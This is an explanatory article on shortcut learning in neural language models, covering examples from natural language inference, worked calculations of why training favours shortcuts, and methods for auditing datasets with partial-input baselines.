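# Shortcut learning in neural language models and auxiliary supervision as a remedy

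## What shortcut learning is

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model learns an easier rule than the one its designers intended, because the easier rule gives the right answer on nearly all its training examples. The model does well on ordinary tests but fails on inputs where the easier rule gives the wrong answer. A standard example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

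The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". Both hypotheses contain exactly the same words, all of which occur in the premise. A model that only checks which words the sentences share must therefore give the same answer for both hypotheses and get one wrong. If it has learned that shared words mean entailment, it will wrongly predict that the premise entails "The doctor paid the actor".

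McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 training pairs that support that rule and 261 that contradict it in MultiNLI, a large collection of crowd-written sentence pairs. "Entailment" is therefore the right answer for 89% of the pairs the rule applies to. The rule is more accurate in SNLI, an older dataset built on photo captions. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, such a hypothesis is an entailment roughly 96% of the time. Test data from the same source have the same proportions, so the rule appears as reliable there as in training. But it applies to only a small share of the pairs, so a model with a high overall score must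 be using other cues as well.

The example supplies a meaning for each of the basic terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | The task the designers want the model to perform, on any input it may meet | Deciding whether the premise makes the hypothesis true |
| Derivative task | An easier task that yields the same labels on most of the training data | Deciding whether the premise contains all the hypothesis's words |
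| Shortcut | A decision rule that solves the derivative task and fails where the two tasks part | "All words shared, so answer entailment" |
| Core feature | A property of the input that determines the label under the intended task | Whether the two sentences agree on who paid whom |
| Spurious correlation | A statistical link between an input property and the label that the intended task does not license | Full word overlap goes with the label "entailment" |
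| Counterexample | An example on which the shortcut gives the wrong label | The doctor who supposedly paid the actor |

The literature uses the term "shortcut" more loosely, and many papers apply it to the feature itself. Others, such as *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), divide the training data into majority groups, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and minority groups, where it does not. These minority examples correspond to the counterexamples in the table.

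The word "spurious" covers both features that a model should ignore and features that it should only rely on less. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give the name of a film's director as an example of the first kind, since replacing Spielberg with someone else leaves a favourable review favourable. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is of the second kind, because a model still needs it to judge entailment. They start from the entailed hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" and replace one word at a time. "The teacher paid the doctor", "The actor liked the doctor" and "The actor paid the guard" no longer follow from the premise, but the near-synonymous "An actor paid the doctor" still does. Overlap therefore has a high *probability of necessity*, the chance that changing the feature changes the label. Its *probability of sufficiency*,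 the chance that adding the feature to an example without it produces the label, is low.

No one can tell which correlations are spurious just by counting how often features and labels occur together. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines reviewers who like pizza and write "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" then correlate with positive reviews, and recognizing that only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious requires knowledge of the task.

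### Training and the ordinary test

Most of the research on shortcuts in language concerns models that learn in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words across a large body of raw text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. BERT, the Google model from 2018 that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MultiNLI, is typical. During fine-tuning the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss small:

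average loss = (1/N) × [loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example N]

The loss on an example is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training a model to minimise the average loss is called empirical risk minimisation. A correct answer lowers the loss however the model reached it, and every example has the same weight. The 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule therefore count for about an eighth as much as the 2,158 that support it. As McCoy and colleagues point out, even this overstates their influence, because 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"). A model can label those correctly by learning a second shortcut, that a negation in only one of the two sentences means contradiction, and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

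Researchers usually evaluate such a model by setting aside a random portion of the data before training and measuring accuracy on it afterwards. This assumes that inputs X and labels Y occur together with the same frequencies in training and testing, which Du, He and colleagues (2022) write as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y) in their survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. Accuracy under that condition is called *in-distribution accuracy*. When the two distributions differ, the test data are shifted, or out-of-distribution. The survey reports that this lowers the accuracy of BERT's smaller version by more than 20% on language-understanding tasks. A *challenge set* is an extreme case of such a shift, with examples chosen so that one particular shortcut gives wrong answers. McCoy and colleagues built the challenge set HANS this way to target word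 overlap. Accuracy on a challenge set is called *robust accuracy*.

In-distribution accuracy can fail to reveal a shortcut, and choosing the model with the best held-out score may even favor one that relies more on it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies a simplified setting, linear regression with one core and one spurious feature. It proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and error on in-distribution test data, so some reliance can lower the error.

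### Kinds of shortcut in language tasks

Du and colleagues sort the shortcuts of language models into four groups, and the grouping has held up reasonably well.

The simplest shortcuts depend on single words. Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no" and "never" in an SNLI hypothesis are strong signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" is another, because an annotator asked to contradict a caption about any activity can write that somebody is asleep.

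A model can use an overlap shortcut only when it has two texts to compare, as in the example of the doctor and the actor. In reading comprehension, the two texts are the question and the passage, and the model can take its answer from wherever their words match.

A model can learn to rely on an answer's position when the answers in its training data tend to appear in the same place. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on question-answering examples whose answers were all in the first sentence of the passage. Its F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) was 85.81% on new questions with answers in the first sentence, but 12.12% when the answer came later.

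Style shortcuts are harder to spot because no single word reveals them. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe beer reviews in which casual writers give high ratings and professional critics, who write formally, give low ones. A model can learn to predict low ratings for formal prose. They also describe concept shortcuts, a category missing from the survey. If beers with a good aroma usually get high ratings for mouthfeel, a model can predict the mouthfeel rating from remarks about aroma.

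Models prompted without fine-tuning show some of the same weaknesses. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, appended trivially true statements such as "and green is not red" to NLI hypotheses, which adds a negation without changing the correct label. The accuracy of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Some of that drop may be due to the oddness of the added text rather than the negation, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

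### The origin of the idea

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before German audiences in the early twentieth century, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to the questioner's small involuntary movements, and that it failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight.

Researchers have used several terms for machine-learning models being right for the wrong reasons, including "Clever Hans", after the horse, and "dataset bias". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) united these ideas under one concept and defined shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as real-world use.

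Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by narrowing down the set of possible decision rules. Only some rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on held-out data from the same distribution; the rest have overfitted. Shortcuts work on the held-out data but fail on shifted data, where the intended rule still works. They demonstrate this with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify by location. Shape and location fitted the training pictures equally well, and nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature.

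Researchers have found it harder to agree on a formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, identify three in use. Some researchers define a shortcut feature as one that fails under shifted data, some as one with no causal link to the label, and some as one that is fragile under small adversarial changes to the input. Li, Gai and Zhang propose comparing two features using pairs of examples. For a set of pairs, the score is the share where the model gives both examples the same answer, minus the share where the true labels match.

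For example, a model might use only word overlap to label examples as entailment or non-entailment. When two examples differ in overlap but share the core feature, their labels match but the model's answers differ, so the score is −1. When they differ only in the core feature, their labels differ but the model's answers match, so the score is +1. The *shortcut bias* is half the difference between the scores, (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, which is the highest possible value. A model that follows the core feature scores 0 in both cases, so its shortcut bias is 0.

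The definition is exact but very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has a core feature, every model whose accuracy lies strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut feature relative to it. Under this definition, all imperfect models take shortcuts, so the useful question is which shortcuts they take and on what inputs those shortcuts fail.

Researchers have also applied the concept beyond fine-tuned classifiers. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, survey shortcut learning in models that pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) applies the concept to training on worked reasoning problems, where some examples teach a model what to answer instead of how to reason. Shortcut learning remains an open problem. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation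 for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, try to remove shortcuts after training by averaging a model's predictions over edited versions of each input.

### Two sources of shortcuts

The overlap rule comes from regularities in the data, whose origin is fairly clear in this case. SNLI's annotators were given a caption and asked to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Deleting words from the caption is a quick way to write a true sentence, and inserting "not" is a quick way to write a false one. Other regularities come from the world itself. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of cows, which image models recognise partly by the grass they usually stand on. Counterexamples are possible in both cases, and a designer can look for more of them.

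A shortcut can also arise from the way the training task is set up. Text generators usually train by *teacher forcing*, predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the correct preceding tokens instead of their own. Those correct tokens can give away too much of the answer. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studies the path-star task, a small graph-search puzzle in which the correct previous step makes almost every next step a trivial look-up, so the model hardly learns to search. Frydenlund generated new examples throughout training, but this did not solve the problem because each example offered the same look-up. The remedy has to change what the model sees or what it must predict.

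### Auxiliary supervision

Many remedies for shortcuts in the data change which examples a model trains on, or how much each one counts. Auxiliary supervision instead gives the model more to learn from in each example. An *auxiliary target* is something the model must predict in training besides the task's own label or output. In the example of the doctor and the actor, it could be the name of the payer in each sentence, or the words in the premise that justify the label. *Input augmentation* adds information to an existing input, such as a note beside each sentence that marks who pays and who receives. The term does not cover adding new sentence pairs here, since that changes the training data. Frydenlund argues that the choice of input is also supervision, because the targets are a function of the input, though people usually use the word only for labels. An auxiliary target is meant to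 help because a count of shared words cannot reveal who paid, so a model that has to name the payer must work it out from the sentence. However, the model can name the payer correctly and still use the word count to decide on entailment.

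## Why training settles on a shortcut

Models often learn a shortcut even when they could learn the intended task, and a remedy has to change whatever makes training favor the shortcut. Most of the suspected causes appear even in a model small enough to work through by hand.

### A two-feature example

Suppose each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two numerical features. The core feature always equals y. The shortcut feature equals 5y on 90% of examples and −5y on the other 10%, the counterexamples. The shortcut is less reliable than the core feature but five times larger. A logistic model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the two products and predicts +1 if the sum is positive. Multiplying that sum by y gives m, the score for the correct label, which is positive when the model is right. The loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−m)).

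Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how fast the average loss falls as the weight grows. For this model, that rate is the average over all examples of

y × feature × 1/(1 + e^m)

The last factor measures how wrong the model still is. It is 0.5 when the score is zero, close to 0 when the model is confidently right and close to 1 when it is confidently wrong. If both weights start at zero, the factor is 0.5 everywhere, and the gradients have these sizes:

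- core weight: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- shortcut weight: 0.5 × (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5) = 2

A step of size 0.1 sets the core weight to 0.05 and the shortcut weight to 0.2. The score for the correct label is then 0.05 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.05 on ordinary examples and 0.05 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.95 on counterexamples, so the model follows the shortcut and is right 90% of the time.

A shortcut of scale B that agrees with the label on a share p of the examples has a first gradient of 0.5 × B × (2p − 1), so a large scale can make up for poor reliability. A shortcut of scale 5 that agreed with the label only 70% of the time would still start with a gradient of 1, twice that of the perfect core feature.

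### Longer training and memorisation

Continuing the same calculation shows the model correcting itself.

| Step | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Score, ordinary examples | Score, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.05 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1.48 | −1.32 |
| 12 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 2.27 | −1.73 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.29 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.22 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

After the first step, the "how wrong" factor is 0.26 on an ordinary example and 0.72 on a counterexample, so each counterexample changes the weights almost three times as much. Both kinds of example raise the core weight, but counterexamples lower the shortcut weight, while ordinary examples raise it. After about a dozen steps, the counterexamples' effect is the larger one and the shortcut weight starts to fall. By about step 100, the model starts getting the counterexamples right.

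The correction is slow and never quite finishes. The shortcut's contribution to the score levels off near 1.1, while the core weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) prove for a family of such tasks that the shortcut's share relative to the core feature's shrinks like 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it requires squaring the time. The model picks up the correlation early, while gradients are large, and later gradients are too small to remove it quickly. Nagarajan and colleagues saw the same effect in neural networks when they duplicated the ordinary images in a balanced training set until these outnumbered the counterexamples ten to one. The networks relied more on the shortcut even though the copies added no new information.

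The correction may not happen if the model can recognise individual examples. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a model on nearly the same data, with 90% agreement and a fivefold difference in scale. It first learned the shortcut and then moved to the core feature, as in the table. When they added a set of random numbers, unrelated to the label, to each example, the model used those numbers to memorise the counterexamples. Its training loss fell to zero, which left no gradient to strengthen the core feature, and it failed on new counterexamples.

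A model can memorise an example with small weights when each example has many random numbers. Suppose each has 298, drawn from a standard bell curve, and the model's weights on them are one counterexample's numbers multiplied by 0.01 and by the sign of its label. These weights move that example's score toward its label by about 0.01 × 298 ≈ 3. They move any other example's score by only about 0.01 × √298 ≈ 0.17, up or down.

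In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on this case, with 1,000 examples and a shortcut ten times the scale of the core feature. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model was right on every training example. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it was right less than 40% of the time, although the core feature still predicted the label perfectly. Puli's thesis, *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution* (2024), reports the same failure in a two-layer neural network. A penalty on large weights raised the linear model's test accuracy only to about 50%.

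Sentences contain many identifying details that a language model can use to memorise them. There is some evidence that models memorise examples in realistic data. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a model's confidence in a training image would drop if that image were left out of training. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures where the background usually matches the species, the estimated drop was larger for birds on the wrong background. They also designed a training method that discounts whatever a model predicts correctly on examples it has not seen. On MultiNLI, this method raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 67.9% to 74.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.4%. However, pre-trained models can also generalise from a few counterexamples instead of memorising them.

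### Availability and predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two properties that compete in the worked example. A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label. In that example, it is 100% for the core feature and 90% for the shortcut. A feature's *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They made a feature more available by increasing its scale, and less available by passing it through layers of random nonlinear functions that a model would have to undo.

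The core feature was right only 90% of the time, so even the statistically best classifier would give the shortcut some weight. The study therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. Networks favoured the more available feature when both were equally predictive. If the difference in scale was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. This preference was stronger in deeper networks.

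Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues support the contrast with a proof about very wide two-layer networks. In a linear network, a feature's scale does not affect the network's relative sensitivity to it. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ depends on its predictivity. μ increases from 0 at 50% predictivity to 1.04 at 85% and 1.28 at 90%. The ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to a shortcut with 85% predictivity than to a core feature with 90% once the shortcut's scale is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's. The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it relies on approximations, including little variation within each class.

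This seems to conflict with the result of Puli and colleagues, whose linear model failed badly. The results differ because Hermann and colleagues spread their two features over 100 input numbers but added no independent noise, so a linear model had nothing to memorise with. A linear model is unaffected by availability only under such conditions.

Availability also has an effect in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on the Waterbirds dataset and then made the background less available by shrinking it or removing its colour. Accuracy rose on birds shown against the wrong background. This suggests a remedy: make the shortcut harder to detect, without changing the labels or the mix of examples.

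### Simple features first

Many researchers attribute shortcuts to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules before complex ones. Simplicity is hard to define. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to draw the best boundary between two classes using only that feature. A feature that needs one straight cut is simpler than one that needs a boundary that crosses back and forth.

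In one experiment, each image was a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Several large image networks used only the digit, and swapping the photographs did not change their answers. The photographs were not too hard to classify, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

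In another experiment, the training data contained a simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex features that always predicted it. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on ordinary test data. When the data did not contain the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. A preference for simplicity can lower accuracy even on in-distribution data, and predictivity alone cannot explain this.

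These results may not fully carry over to other data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that this kind of evidence comes from partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define there. The bias may also be less absolute than it looked. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the digits and photographs again and finds networks that do attend to the photographs, by working with the top-ranked components of what networks learn.

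In language models, the evidence is mostly about the order in which patterns are learned. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models during training, collects findings that they first match the frequencies of single words and then those of word pairs. It also offers the rival explanation that models may favour patterns that are over-represented in the data, and that those patterns may happen to be simple. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes how an easy pattern can hold back a harder one. A model can often predict the same text from a familiar phrase, a style or its meaning. Once it has learned the easiest of these, the loss drops, even if it has learned nothing about the meaning. As a remedy, the paper proposes repeating or rephrasing the examples that are hard for the model.

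Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the preference into a prediction about the amount of data. They treat learning as compression. The total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on all N training examples:

total cost = cost of the rule + N × average cost per label

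The first term favours simple rules when data are scarce, and the second favours accurate rules when data are plentiful. Suppose the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. Correcting the shortcut's predictions takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the core rule gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the correction takes only 0.08 bits per example, and the core rule gives a shorter total only after about 12,400 examples. More data can therefore remove a shortcut, but much more is needed when counterexamples are rare.

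More data can also do harm. Real datasets may contain complex cues that work only for the sources they came from, and a large enough training set makes those worth learning too. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits, using colour as the simple shortcut and a large set of small watermarks as the complex one. The networks switched features in the predicted order. Simplicity bias leads networks to simple shortcuts but protects against complex ones, so removing it altogether would not be a safe remedy.

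### Margins

Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity cannot fully explain why models rely on shortcuts, because in their experiment the core feature and the shortcut are each a single number, and so equally simple. They attribute the reliance to the loss function. The logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, never quite reaches zero, so training can always lower it further by enlarging the weights. As the weights grow, the ratio between them approaches that of the *max-margin* classifier, which is the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every training example a score, or *margin*, of at least 1.

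A shortcut feature with large values helps keep the weights small. Suppose 10 of 100 training examples are counterexamples to the shortcut, the shortcut feature is five times as large as the core feature, and each example also contains 1,000 random numbers. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of the squared weights is 1. A shortcut weight of 0.2 also gives the ordinary examples a score of 1 but leaves the counterexamples at −1. Using the random numbers to memorise the counterexamples and raise their scores by 2 adds about 4 × 10/1,000 = 0.04 to the sum. The shortcut weight adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of about 0.08. Correcting for the side effects of memorisation on other examples raises the total somewhat, but it stays far below 1.

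Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut's scale is large enough, and there is enough noise for the classifier to memorise examples. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so using a smaller model does not necessarily prevent it.

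Nagarajan and colleagues find a related problem that arises without added noise. In real data, separating more examples by their core features takes larger weights, perhaps because bigger samples include harder cases. A model can keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for most examples and the core features only for the few counterexamples. The shortcut's share eventually fades in the worked example because relying on the shortcut this way doesn't allow smaller weights on its four-point data.

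Puli and colleagues propose rewarding equal margins instead of large ones. A model using a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, whereas one using the shortcut gives ordinary examples larger margins than counterexamples. They tried four loss functions that penalise margins above a certain level. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity, these raised worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% when models were tuned on validation data with the groups marked. Without those marks, accuracy rose from 60.7% to between 65.6% and 67.8%.

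Shortcut learning has causes other than margins. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example changes the output on others. They treat the training data as clusters. Most examples are in large clusters where the shortcut holds, and a few are in small ones where it fails. The network learns the features of the large clusters first.

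Those features can also dominate after training has finished. For a network trained on squared error, with clusters centred at distance 1 from the origin in unrelated directions, the weight on a cluster's direction is

share of the data / (variance within clusters + share of the data)

If two clusters contain 45% and 5% of the examples and the variance within each is 0.5, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the larger cluster counts about five times as much. If the variance is 0.001, the weights are almost equal. The imbalance in cluster size matters because examples within a cluster differ from one another.

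Lim and colleagues then prove that a very strong penalty on large scores, of the kind Puli and colleagues used, leads to the same decision boundary as squared error, so the shortcut can survive margin control. The two results are compatible because Puli and colleagues assume a noiseless core feature, which lets a model give every example exactly the same score. When features vary, as real ones do, margin control helps but does not guarantee success. Lim and colleagues' theory covers only linear networks and idealised clusters, but their experiments with ResNet-18 are consistent with it.

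### Frequent words

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, offer an explanation specific to text. They rank words by *local mutual information* with a label:

p(word, label) × log [p(label given word) / p(label)]

A word scores high if it is both common and associated with the label. The ranking has a short head of mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation, and a long tail of rarer words that carry more of the meaning. On this account, models learn the head first and the tail poorly.

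The researchers fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and estimated how much each word contributed to the model's answers. In 25.3% of the training examples, the most influential word was in the top 5% of the ranking, and in 66.0%, at least one of the three most influential words was. Since such words make up much of any English sentence, these figures alone are weak evidence that the model prefers them.

Du and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from an experiment with a planted shortcut. They put an unusual quotation mark before the hypothesis in 10% of the training examples labelled "entailment" and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed, but when they added the mark to every hypothesis in a test set, the model always answered "entailment". The mark was rare but easy to detect, and it never appeared with another label in training.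 Their remedy is to train the model to be less confident on examples with strong shortcuts.

### Data, learner or labels

Researchers disagree about which of these causes is fundamental, partly because each answer favours a different kind of remedy.

The worked example supports the view that the data cause shortcuts, because its first gradient, 0.5 × B × (2p − 1), is zero when the shortcut agrees with the label half the time, whatever the shortcut's scale. Real networks respond to the same kind of imbalance, as the duplicated images and the planted quotation mark show. The data can be balanced by adding counterexamples, removing ordinary examples or changing how much each one counts, but balance is not always enough. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that a preference for simplicity can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no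 obvious shortcut, because one group is harder for the model to learn. Models can also show a shortcut that their task data lack, as happens with SWAG, a commonsense test. Puli and colleagues point out that changing the weight of examples does not alter the max-margin solution a model reaches when it is trained long enough to separate the data. Removing examples does change that solution, but it leaves less data and makes overfitting more likely.

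The best evidence that the learner is responsible for shortcuts comes from experiments that keep the data fixed. Hermann and colleagues changed only a network's activation function and got a different degree of shortcut bias. Puli and colleagues changed only the loss, and a network that had done worse than chance scored 100% on the same artificial task. People who hold this view have reason to favour new loss functions, different architectures or limits on memorisation. Defenders of the data-based view can answer that the learner's preferences do damage only because the data contain a correlation to exploit. In addition, some preference for simplicity is useful according to Marty and colleagues' theory, and Lim and colleagues show that correcting one bias can leave another in place.

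The remaining view is that the labels *underspecify* the task, meaning that several rules fit them equally well but behave differently on other inputs. The digits and photographs are examples, as are Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons. Even a better learner could not have determined from the labels which feature the designers cared about. The remedy is to supply the missing information, either with examples on which the rules give different answers or with auxiliary supervision that indicates which features matter.

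Many datasets, including MultiNLI, contain counterexamples to the shortcut, and in Shah and colleagues' second experiment the labels clearly favoured the complex features over the simple one. Counterexamples rule out a model that relies only on the shortcut, but a model that also memorises the exceptions still fits every label. A finite training set can therefore remain underspecified even when it contains evidence against the shortcut. Extra supervision can also fail if it reveals too much, as in Frydenlund's path-star task.

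The three explanations overlap, and a remedy's success does not show which one is right. In the worked example, balancing the data, shrinking the shortcut's scale or preventing memorisation would each help, with no change to the model, the labels or the core feature.

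## Finding shortcuts in a dataset

Many remedies require someone to identify the shortcut first, and the easiest place to look for one is the dataset. A typical audit starts by training a model on only part of the input, then checks whether single words correlate with the labels, then searches for patterns that nobody has thought to list.

### Training on part of the input

An NLI label describes how two sentences relate, so a model given only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always predicts the most common label. If it does better, something in the hypotheses helps predict the labels. Researchers call such a model a *partial-input baseline*, and some remedies reuse it during training as a bias-only model.

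Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone in SNLI and MultiNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues independently did the same with a neural network on ten datasets (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). Schuster, Shah and colleagues applied the idea to FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia, by training BERT on the claims without the evidence (*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, 2019).

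| Dataset | Study | Accuracy on part of the input | Always guessing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| FEVER | Schuster and colleagues | 61.7% | 33.3% |

The best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested on SNLI scored 86.5%. Their simple classifier, which did not use the premises, achieved 63% of that model's lead over guessing.

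Many of the cues come from the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. SNLI's instructions included a worked example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed sentence, "There are animals outdoors", replaced a specific word with a general one and dropped the number. The neutral sentence added a purpose, "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment, and purpose clauses indicate a neutral hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. "Cat" indicates contradiction, probably because so many captions describe dogs. Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

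FEVER's workers produced false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. Schuster and colleagues found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 90% of the occurrences of "yet to" in the training data are in claims labeled "refuted".

A model might also do well without the evidence because it learned the facts in earlier training. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained a network that had not been trained on Wikipedia. It scored 57.3% with word vectors learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones. Prior knowledge of word meanings therefore contributed little to that network's score, though it may explain some of BERT's higher score.

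Not all cues come from people's writing habits. On one dataset, built automatically from judgments about the participants in events, Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for a full model (80.6%). Many of the dataset's hypotheses are easy to judge without the premise, such as claims that experts or a campaign were sentient. In another dataset, a program created non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in unsuitable words, which often broke the grammar. In samples of hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones.

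### What a partial-input score can show

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI data and models, points out that a score above chance shows that a cue exists but not what the cue is. The score also doesn't show whether a model trained on the full input uses the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tests this by changing the inputs to such models. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models that judge where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong.

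The score is more informative when compared with a full model's score as well as with chance. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pre-trained relative of BERT, scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence. On two other fact-checking datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, it did better with the claim alone. The second text in those datasets is not evidence for or against the claim, so the task does not require it.

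Similar scores can also mean that a task is too hard for the full model. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples designed to fool strong models. In the second of three rounds, RoBERTa scored 43.3% with the premise and hypothesis and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. The premise was necessary, but the model could hardly use it.

Two models can have similar accuracies but disagree on many examples. If a full model scores 65% and a partial one 60%, the full model may fix the partial model's errors on 5% of the examples and add none, or fix errors on 25% and add new ones on 20%. *Auditing Failure Attribution* therefore reports new errors as well as fixed ones.

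A dataset can still contain shortcuts even if a partial-input model scores at chance. A hypothesis-only model cannot detect the overlap rule from the doctor and actor example, because overlap exists only between two sentences. Nor can it detect any other cue that combines a word in the premise with a word in the hypothesis. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from SNLI, where the hypothesis "A boy is crying" tends to be a contradiction when the premise mentions a camera, since people in such captions are usually smiling at it.

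In an extreme case, half the premises contain "camera" and, independently, half the hypotheses contain "crying". The label is "contradiction" if a pair contains both words or neither, and "entailment" otherwise. Each word then occurs equally often with both labels, so a model that sees only one sentence of each pair scores 50%, while one that sees both can score 100% by checking for the two words.

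### Testing single words

Counting words can identify some of the cues behind a high partial-input score. Earlier studies often ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the share of examples containing a word that have a given label, divided by that label's share of the whole dataset. When the labels are balanced, PMI ranks words by the first share alone, and rare words rank highest by chance. Gururangan and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 100 to every count.

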